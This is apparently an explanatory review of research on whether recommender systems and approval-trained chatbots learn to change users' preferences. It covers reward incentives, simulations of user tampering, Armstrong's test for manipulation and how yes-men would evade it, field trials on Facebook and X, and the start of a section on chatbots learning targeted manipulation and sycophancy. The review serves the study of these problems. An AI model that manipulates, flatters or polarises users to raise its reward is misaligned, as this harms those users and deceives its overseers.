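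Another of the paper's examples comes closer to Russell's worry about people who are easier to satisfy. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. If the system changes her, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her would rather the system left her alone. Yet over two steps, the system earns 10 by leaving her alone and 25 (0 + 25) by influencing her and then stopping. Over longer horizons, the system maximises real-time reward by influencing her at every step except the last, because the changed person gives higher scores.

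Training adds up the marks people give before and after a system changes them, so the incentive to change them remains even if the two sets of marks aren't on the same scale and the total is meaningless. That would be a good objection to using real-time reward to measure how well someone's life is going, but it doesn't affect how the system is trained. For example, a video service that counts minutes watched gives each minute the same weight before and after the viewer changes.

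### Fanatics and yes-men

Bob and the generous marker are different kinds of people, and which kind a system produces affects whether anyone could detect what it was doing. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI whose task is to satisfy human preferences and which can alter them through drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. Such an AI would get people to adopt whichever goal it could most easily score well on, and would make them fanatics.

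Armstrong noticed that the choice of goal would depend on arbitrary details in how the programmers set up the scoring. Suppose the AI can earn 10 points from a person who cares only about stamps and 8 from one who cares only about chess. It will turn people into stamp collectors. If the programmers had doubled the scale for chess, the AI could earn 16 points from a chess player, so it would turn people into chess players instead. An AI that could not influence people would have no such reason to favour one hobby. Armstrong hoped to use this as a test. If small changes in the AI's starting values greatly change what people end up wanting, the AI is probably manipulating them.

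The test fails if the AI turns people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men are useful whichever goal is easiest, so an AI would have reason to create them under many different scoring schemes. Changing the scale would then barely affect the result, and the test would miss the manipulation.

This thought experiment involves an AI with extraordinary powers, but the distinction also applies to ordinary software. If the users of one app all took up the same odd belief, researchers could compare them with people who used a different app. A general readiness to accept whatever software suggests would be harder to detect, especially if several companies' products encouraged it at once, because there might be no unaffected group left for comparison.

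### How far ahead training looks

The pattern in Bob's case holds more generally. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple DR-MDPs in which a person has two cognitive states, the original and the changed. They assume that there are finitely many possible situations, that every action has a definite result, that the system can reach a point where it is able to change the person, and that the change is permanent. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn while the person is unchanged, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

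A system can learn to change people because it gives up a fixed amount of reward to change someone and then gains extra reward at every step afterward. If it loses 1,000 points changing a person who then yields one extra point per step, it breaks even after 1,000 further steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops pushing, but similar arithmetic applies to him.

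These conditions limit how far the theorem applies to real services. It gives no reason to expect influence if changed people yield less reward than unchanged ones. It also doesn't guarantee that the horizon is long enough in practice, since users may delete an app before the company has recovered its costs. Real people have more than two cognitive states, and many of their changes wear off.

An obvious precaution is to keep the horizon short. A system trained on only five steps of reward can't learn a strategy that takes six to carry out, and the short horizon may also make quicker strategies unrewarding. However, a short horizon can also create an incentive of its own. Clickbait increases engagement now but later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon will choose clickbait for a user who still trusts it, because its reward doesn't include the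 later loss. With a longer horizon, it would recommend proper news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could also make it long enough to reward addiction. An incentive to influence people can also appear at one horizon and disappear at a longer one. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the system must commit at the start either to leaving a person alone, for 1 point per step, or to influencing them. Influence scores −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each time as its benefits run out. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points in total and leaving the person alone earns 5. Over six steps, influence earns 10 to the alternative's 6 and becomes the best policy. It remains the best up to fifteen steps and falls behind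 again at sixteen. A designer who tested this system at horizons of three and twenty steps would find no incentive to influence people at either, and might wrongly conclude that a horizon of ten was safe.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Some recommenders choose one video at a time by predicting a longer-term result, such as how long the user will keep watching in that session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Such a recommender doesn't plan its later choices, but the session length it predicts depends partly on them. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, the recommender should approach the policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would have found. This requires accurate predictions, which are difficult to make while users and videos keep changing. Real services also filter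 and reorder their recommendations, which may weaken the effect.

### Incentives that a change of method reveals

Experiments with small programs show that a designer can easily misjudge this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their results by changing the data they later receive. For example, a program that predicts clicks can improve its results by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the program, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The program *pursues* the incentive only if it actually behaves that way.

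The researchers built two very simple tests. In one, a program guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict from then on. The program can therefore reduce its future errors by making a worse guess now.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while having cooperated in the previous round earns a whole point more. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for more later, much as a recommender might show an unpopular video that creates a new taste.

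Programs trained with ordinary methods almost never failed either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the programs often failed the tests, although they were rewarded in the same way as before. Selection could favour copies that had given up reward earlier and were now benefiting from it, even though no copy had learned to look ahead.

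A standard method called Q-learning could fail without any such selection. When the researchers gave it an unusual starting position and a made-up memory of an earlier round, it learned in 10 of 30 runs to cooperate most of the time. It repeated its moves so often that cooperating mostly coincided with the benefits of earlier cooperation, and it therefore overestimated the value of cooperating. With an ordinary start it always learned to defect, so this result shows only that the failure is possible.

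Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. The recommender was trained to predict clicks, not to influence users, and in some runs population-based training kept the copies that predicted best.

Those runs reached high accuracy sooner. They also changed users' interests faster and by more, and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. The simulation both selected people and changed them, since it drove away some types of user and altered the tastes of those who stayed.

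At low accuracy, programs with population-based training caused less change than programs without it. They caused more only once their accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a program has to predict people fairly well before it can benefit from changing them.

The experiment shows that a routine change of training method can increase a system's influence on its users, even if the designers never alter the goal. It can't show that real readers respond this way, because the researchers built the shifts in taste and loyalty into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude picture of reality. The pattern also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users, and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

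One remedy worked in the two simple tests. The researchers moved each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so it rarely benefited from its own sacrifices. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, moving the programs made no significant difference to how much users changed. Each copy of the audience had developed differently, so what worked with one no longer suited the next, and programs without population-based training learned less well.

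### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

A system that can change people has an incentive to do so only if the changed people produce more of whatever the system is rewarded for. An app rewarded for pleasing its readers might be able to make them furious with it, but it would have no incentive to do so.

Even where an incentive exists, the system has to try the behaviour before training can reinforce it. Suppose a reader changes only after fourteen angry headlines in a row, and a news app begins by choosing at random each day between an angry headline and a calm one. Fourteen choices in a row will all be angry about once in 16,000 attempts. This might never happen on a small app, but on an app with 100 million readers it would happen about 6,000 times in a fortnight. If every angry headline makes the reader slightly more likely to return, though, training can reinforce each small gain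 and produce the same behaviour gradually, without a lucky run.

The later benefit then has to affect how training adjusts the system. It can do so if training counts rewards over a long horizon or, as the experiments with population-based training show, if training selects among versions of the system. The benefit must also be large enough to detect. Readers might open a news app more often because of an election or bad weather, and training could miss the effect of last week's headlines among these other causes. With enough data, training could detect the effect, but it might also find an easier way to earn reward. Krueger and colleagues note that an incentive to drive users away may have no effect if better predictions bring larger gains.

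A system that can plan relies less on trial and error. If it has already learned that frightened people check the news more often, it could predict that frightening them would raise its reward, without having to try every sequence of headlines. It would still need to have the reward, or something the reward brings, as a goal.

Chatbots also start with an advantage over a program that chooses at random, because they already imitate human flattery and persuasion. Training on ratings only has to make these habits more common. A chatbot doesn't need a long time horizon either, because a single answer can win the rater over. But if each rater judges one answer and then moves on, training can't reward a change that takes weeks to produce, so it would be much better suited to teaching a chatbot to please people quickly.

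## Does an AI gain more from predictable people or from informative ones?

A system rewarded for predicting people gains when they become predictable, while a system that learns from people gains when they supply information it doesn't already have. People who worry about recommender systems often fear that the first kind will make its users dull and alike, whereas those who fear that AI will farm humanity for data usually imagine the second kind, which has a use for interesting people.

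Suppose an app asks each user the same yes-or-no question every day and knows from experience how likely each user is to say yes. Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. An answer with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely answer carries more than a likely one. The average over both answers is the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance that the user says yes | How often the best guess is right | Average information per answer |
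|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 80% | about 0.72 bits |
| 95% | 95% | about 0.29 bits |

If the app's owner sells predictions, the user at 95% is the best of the three. If the owner wants information, three or four of her answers provide as much as one answer from the user at even odds.

Entropy measures surprise, though, and a surprising answer may teach nothing. If a man answers by tossing a fair coin, each answer carries a full bit, but a thousand of them won't help the app predict the next one. If another man has a firm opinion that the app hasn't yet discovered, his first answer also carries one bit, and it settles all the later ones. A learner gains from people like him, who are hard to predict at first but have something stable to discover. Once the learner knows his opinion, it can predict all his answers to that question, so it has to ask him something else or find somebody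 new.

Developers already make use of surprising cases. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes "dynamic benchmarks". Developers keep adding cases that current models get wrong to these tests, hoping that later models will learn from the mistakes. A person whom models always predict correctly would have no such cases to contribute.

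### Two ways to make a better forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because an influential forecast would change what people did. Researchers now call such a prediction performative. It can make itself come true, as when a bank decides that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. It can also defeat itself. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

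*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. This is too broad, since a forecast can affect the outcome only if somebody publishes it or acts on it.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, instead let the data depend on the model that the developer deploys. They judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this into two parts:

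error after deployment = error on people as they are now + change in error caused by deployment

A developer can reduce the first part by fitting the model to people more closely, which the paper calls learning. The developer can reduce the second by moving people to where the model makes smaller errors, which the paper calls steering.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a group of people answering a question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% would say yes after a neutral forecast of 50%, and that each point above 50% in the forecast raises the share who say yes by a fifth of a point. The developer scores the model by squared error, the squared gap between the forecast and the answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

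| How the developer sets the forecast | Forecast | Share who then say yes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrains on new data until it stops changing | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimises error after deployment | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The developer who retrains sees 74% say yes and raises the forecast to 74%. That pushes the true share to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%. This is a stable point: the model is the best one for the data it produces, so further retraining doesn't change it. The optimum is the model with the lowest error once people have responded to it. Here, that model forecasts 83.3% when only 76.7% will say yes. The overestimate adds some error, but it also makes people's answers more one-sided, which reduces error by more. Each answer then carries about 0.78 bits of information, compared with 0.88 after a neutral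 forecast, so the change that helps a predictor gives a learner less information.

A stable model can also be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a constructed case in which methods for finding stable points lead to the model with the highest performative risk. A firm that only checked its model against fresh data could not detect this.

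Retraining takes each new batch of data as given, so it changes people only as a by-product. To find the optimum, a developer has to compare what people do after different models are deployed. Platforms do this with A/B tests, which show different versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists such tests among the ways of choosing a model by its results after deployment. A firm could therefore end up steering its users just by keeping whichever version did best.

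A firm could also make people more predictable on purpose. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a fictitious ride-sharing company that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers will use its app while driving. The company makes forecasts for a sample of drivers, then spends a week adjusting their notifications until their behaviour matches the forecasts. The accuracy impresses the insurer, but the drivers with high forecasts now drive more dangerously.

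Their algebra gives a reason to expect people to become more alike. A model's expected squared error has three sources: bias, or systematic error about a type of person; variance, or error from having too little data; and noise, or variation among people who look identical to the model. The company can cancel bias by shifting average behaviour to match the prediction. If the model is already right on average, such a shift makes its predictions worse, and the company can gain only by making similar people behave more alike. As a model improves, a larger share of its remaining error comes from people's individuality, so a company with a very good model has little left to gain except by reducing that individuality.

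### How far a firm can move people

All this depends on whether people respond to the system. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the greatest average change it could cause in a chosen group of people by changing its algorithm. Formally, it is the maximum, over available actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], where z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do if the firm took action f, and dist is the investigator's chosen measure of difference.

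"Performative Power" proves that the accuracy a firm can gain by steering people is at most a constant multiple of its performative power. A firm with no such power can do no better than learn from people as they are. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so a firm with a lot of power may still have little to gain.

In one market model, people change how they present themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power over people, and it has less when they have outside options. When two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any such power in equilibrium. Real services are seldom interchangeable, but the result is relevant to the livestock version of the fear, in which people have no other keeper to turn to.

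Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power on real searches. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. This is strong evidence that a search engine can redirect behaviour. But clicking on a different link is a much smaller change than acquiring a different value, and the experiment didn't test whether the participants themselves had changed afterwards.

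### The dispute over burgers and fries

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* that predictors will push people's values towards simplicity and sameness. A firm with enough power over people's behaviour can in effect bring about the future it predicts. Ammann expects firms to steer people towards predictable behaviour because they profit from it. An AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants might do the same, since it would guess better if the user always asked for a burger and fries and lost interest in unfamiliar dishes. This could happen without anyone intending it. Ammann considers such changes illegitimate because they leave people less able to determine their own values.

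Ammann's evidence is that recommenders tend to favour what is already popular, which makes their recommendations less varied. This doesn't show that people's values have narrowed. If a town's only cinema shows three films, its residents will have very similar viewing habits even if they would like to see different things.

Micah Carroll, whose papers on changing preferences include the examples of Alice and Bob, objected at length in the comments on her post (*All of micahcarroll's Comments + Replies*, AI Alignment Forum). He calls it a misconception that recommenders will necessarily try to make people more predictable. A system might score higher by constantly changing someone's values, provided the values stayed in a range where almost anything it did scored well. He adds that most recommenders choose whatever is most likely to get a click now, which has little to do with how predictable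 the user is later. Clickbait, for example, may get the click but make the user harder to predict.

He also separates influence that training rewards from influence that is a side effect. He thinks the narrowing of recommendations has mostly been a side effect, much as television changed how people got their information without any system trying to change it. The distinction matters because an effect that training rewards should grow as systems get better at earning reward, whereas a side effect might disappear when the method changes.

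Carroll is right that more predictable users aren't always more profitable. A video service that earns money by the minute makes more from a viewer who watches anywhere from three to nine hours a day than from one who reliably watches for an hour. Ammann accepted most of his criticism and agreed that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the commercial setting in which firms use it.

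She also replied that whether an influence counts as a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A recommender may optimise only for the next click while the company running it keeps the versions that earn the most over a year. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues support her, since selection among copies of a program favoured sacrifices that no copy had learned to make by looking ahead. But if the company selects for revenue, selection will favour making users predictable only if predictable users bring in more revenue. Ammann's argument is therefore strongest for firms that sell predictions, like the ride-sharing company, and weaker for those that sell attention.

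Firms that sell attention may still find predictable users easier to serve. Shmueli and Tafti quote Stuart Russell's claim that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. If so, predictable people needn't be alike. In a country split into two hostile political camps, each person's clicks could be easy to predict even though the camps disagree strongly.

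Carroll's point about short-sighted recommenders is less reassuring about the future, because he says in the same comment that many recommenders already try to optimise over several steps and that he expects most advanced systems to do so. He therefore thinks reinforcement learning describes the danger better than performative power, which considers one change to an algorithm at a time. He also objects that talk of firms' power puts the blame on greed, when even a benevolent designer wouldn't know how to specify which changes in a person's values are acceptable.

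### Knowing people's weaknesses

An AI system that learns about people without making them less varied can still use what it learns against them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) starts from the fact that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want. Someone who watches a series late into the night may love it or may be unable to resist its cliff-hangers, so developers have to add assumptions about which habits express values and which are lapses.

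To compare the dangers, they simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day and earns a point if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers describe the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five describe the user's susceptibility to tricks such as cliff-hangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. The chance that the user finishes a video is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user depends only on preferences. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R², and doing something else is worth 0.

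A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video the user would like best, users finished only about 46% of its videos, but their average reward was about 3. A system that began with no knowledge succeeded less than 40% of the time at first and improved as it learned.

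A recommender that started with information only about users' preferences was as good at getting videos watched as one that started with information only about their weaknesses, but the second did more harm. It began by exploiting those weaknesses as fully as it could, while the first had to offer something the user liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that information about people's irrationalities makes an AI more dangerous than information about their values does, however powerful the AI is.

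The model supports a narrower conclusion. The harm follows partly from the assumption that tricks attract viewers without benefiting them, and the advantage of starting with knowledge of users' preferences didn't last. The recommender that started with this knowledge served users worse as it learned their weaknesses, while the one that started with their weaknesses served them better as it learned their preferences. Both moved towards the behaviour of the system that knew everything, so in the long run what they were rewarded for mattered more than what they knew at the start.

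The simulated users never change, so the model shows a recommender exploiting users without shaping them. Learning more about users also helps only up to a point in the model. Users still abandon nearly a quarter of the videos from the recommender that knows everything about them. With the same supply of videos, that recommender could do better only if its users became easier to keep engaged.

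## Have recommender systems changed what people want?

On LessWrong, a sceptic asked what evidence shows that recommender systems change people's preferences to make them easier to predict. The question combines three claims, and people often cite evidence for one as though it supported the others. The first is that feeds change behaviour, such as what people click on and how long they stay. The second is that feeds change people's attitudes or values, in ways that would last after they close the app. The third and most ambitious is that systems change people because doing so raises the systems' reward.

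If a video app puts cooking videos at the top of a man's feed and he watches more of them, his behaviour has changed. If he also starts buying cookbooks and spending his weekends baking, the app has probably changed what he wants. But this doesn't show that the app gets more reward from keen cooks, or that its training favoured cooking videos for that reason. The app may have shown him the videos only because he tended to click on them.

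The claim about behaviour is easier to test than the other two. The order of search results affects which links people click, and experiments on social media have found that the order of a feed affects how long people use it.

### Simulated users

The clearest evidence that a recommender will learn to change people to increase its reward comes from simulations. Researchers can read simulated users' preferences directly, which nobody can do with real people, but the researchers also have to decide how those preferences change.

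In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues represented each user's taste as an angle, and everyone began near 130 degrees. Users were more likely to choose items that matched their taste. They then moved towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their current ones. This was based on an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from people with those tastes.

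They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
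|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. It pushed users strongly towards a narrow range of tastes. With random recommendations, their tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

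The short-sighted recommender pushed people in the same direction, though less strongly. Its training didn't reward it for later gains, so the shift it caused was a side effect. So even if users' tastes have become easier to serve, that isn't enough to show that training rewarded the change.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. Their simulation also assumes that predictable users produce more engagement, so it can't show whether predictable people are worth more to a real company.

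In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political feed that shows a user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users is just three click probabilities, one for each type of source. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that partisan users who see a post from the other side become more likely to click on posts from their own.

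Because of this, a recommender could get more clicks by annoying people first. The most left-wing user in the simulation starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing her 30 left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75%, the simulation's maximum, showing her those eight and then 22 left-wing posts would get about 17 clicks.

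The recommender, trained by Q-learning, learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them mostly left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of post. It showed the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, the posts he already preferred.

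A much simpler program earned a similar reward by choosing the first ten posts at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was about as good. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by forbidding the manipulation, although the random posts would have polarised some users by accident.

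Some research on social media suggests that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a version of this effect that they call greatly simplified, and they show that a standard algorithm can discover and exploit such an effect if it exists. Field experiments are needed to test whether feeds change real people's attitudes.

### Turning the algorithm off

Around the 2020 US presidential election, university researchers worked with Meta to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. They published the first results in 2023. One trial replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than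 the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% and uncivil content fell by 43%. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation, as Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* records, but they found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Another trial removed reshared posts, which cut political news in the feed by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

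*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For some of the trial's 23,377 participants, Facebook ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these participants saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including ideological extremity, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

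The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The trial therefore rules out a large change over three months but not a slight one.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more, either split evenly between the two sides or with three from the side they had just watched. In the other experiment, participants watched a sequence of videos that either stayed about equally extreme or grew more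 extreme.

The slanted recommendations affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect. The opening video, which the researchers assigned at random, did have some effect on moderates, so the surveys could detect a change. But a viewing session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

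### Turning the algorithm on

The trials on Facebook and Instagram took an algorithm away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied people who were new to one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

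Within that quarter, people who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who didn't, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party didn't change. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

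Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and people who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. People who left the algorithmic feed still followed the accounts they had found through it, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts. If the same thing happens on Facebook, switching off its algorithm for three months would do little to undo years of influence.

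The asymmetry might also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The positive result comes from about 1,200 people, who answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds. It is good evidence that X's algorithm changed some people's opinions in 2023, but it doesn't show how long the new opinions would last after those people left the algorithmic feed.

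The effects on X were also small enough that the Facebook trial might have missed similar ones. X's algorithm shifted people's policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations and their views of the Trump investigations by 0.08, both below the 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

Gauthier and colleagues also cite an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts and anti-democratic posts up or down X's algorithmic feed. Moving these posts did affect how people felt about the other party. The experiment shows that a feed can change such feelings, but not that X's own ranking does, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

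### Effects that a short trial could miss

Small changes might build up over time. If a feed moved people by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, the Facebook trial would not have detected it, but the total after ten years would be 0.8. The effect might equally fade or level off, and three months is too short to tell which. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the 2020 project, suggested that the null results may have occurred because the trial was short, because the platforms had been around too long for a brief change to matter, or because people get their information from many other places.

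A trial that changes one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged. If politicians have learned to write angry posts because the algorithm favours them, a participant who switches to a chronological feed will still read politicians' angry posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the 2020 research. In its own experiment, users reported how they felt after reading each tweet. Compared with tweets from a chronological feed, those selected by an engagement-based algorithm made users feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. The paper says it is unclear whether these immediate reactions last.

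These trials also measured mostly political opinions. A feed might not change someone's political opinions but still make her less patient with long books or more interested in expensive clothes. These limitations are not evidence that large long-term effects exist. A feed that slowly made people more moderate or patient would be just as hard to detect in a short trial.

### Testing whether the system gains

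Even the positive result on X doesn't show that making people more conservative increased their engagement. People who switched to the algorithmic feed did become more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, but they also saw more popular posts, with about 13,200 likes on average compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed. Users whose opinions stayed the same may have become just as engaged as those whose opinions changed. Gauthier and colleagues also note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, who might favour certain content whether or not it is profitable.

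Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering suggests a better test. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences. Nobody can create that world, but a company could approximate it by training two versions of a recommender.

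Both versions would learn from people's immediate responses and from their engagement over the following months. The ordinary version would learn to connect each recommendation to the later engagement of the person who received it. The comparison version would instead use the later engagement of someone else, chosen at random from people who had started with similar tastes. It could still learn what people like, but training would not reward it for changing them. Krueger and colleagues used a similar method when they moved programs between copies of a simulated environment.

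The company would then randomly assign users to one of the two versions or to a chronological feed, ideally for several years. The chronological group would show roughly how tastes change without a recommender. Researchers would measure tastes outside the app, by letting everyone choose from the same wide selection, because choices inside the app depend partly on what it offers. The company would also have to keep both versions fixed during the trial. If it repeatedly replaced them with whichever variant earned the most over a year, it could restore the incentive that the comparison version was meant to lack.

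If both versions changed people equally, the change would probably be a side effect. If the ordinary version changed them more, credit for later engagement must have contributed, but perhaps only because that version had learned to avoid boring its users. So the researchers would finish by giving everybody the same feed for a while. If the people whose tastes the ordinary version had changed most were now more engaged than comparable people in the other groups, the claim that the system gained by changing them would be much stronger.

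Researchers could also check whether a recommender gives up clicks now for more engagement later. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed partisans posts they were unlikely to click on, and got more clicks later. A real system might show such posts just to learn a new user's tastes, but it would have less reason to continue once it knew them. If it continued only with people who later became more engaged because of those posts, it would be hard to explain any change in their preferences as a side effect.

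A test like this would need the company's cooperation and would expose people to a system that the researchers suspect of manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues propose a safer first step: train a model of users on records of past recommendations and choices, then simulate how those users would respond to a new recommender. In a trial with simulated users, the model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated how well the manipulative one served users' original tastes, giving it a score of 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. A company could use such a model to decide which recommender to worry about more, but the model might badly underestimate the harm.

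## Do chatbots trained on user approval shape their users?

Chatbot users often rate an answer by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but the answer may already have flattered them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

There is good evidence that training on user approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic. Whether the chatbot then changes its users depends on whether "change" means adopting a different opinion, beginning to rely on the chatbot, or adopting different values. Researchers have measured changes in opinion far better than changes in values.

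### A chatbot that learned whom to flatter

Companies have mostly trained chatbots on the judgements of paid raters. Users' ratings are free and arrive constantly, but they bring an extra risk. A user's message reveals something about the person who will rate the answer, so a chatbot can learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users. With paid raters, it usually has no information about who will mark its answer and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

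Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where training a chatbot on user approval could lead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot that initially behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In every round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the best-rated ones thumbs up and the worst-rated ones thumbs down, and trained the chatbot to give more answers like the first and fewer like the second. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single answers marked good or bad, which is how companies receive ratings from users.

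The simulated users brought four kinds of problem, in about 128,000 variations.

| Situation | What improved the rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
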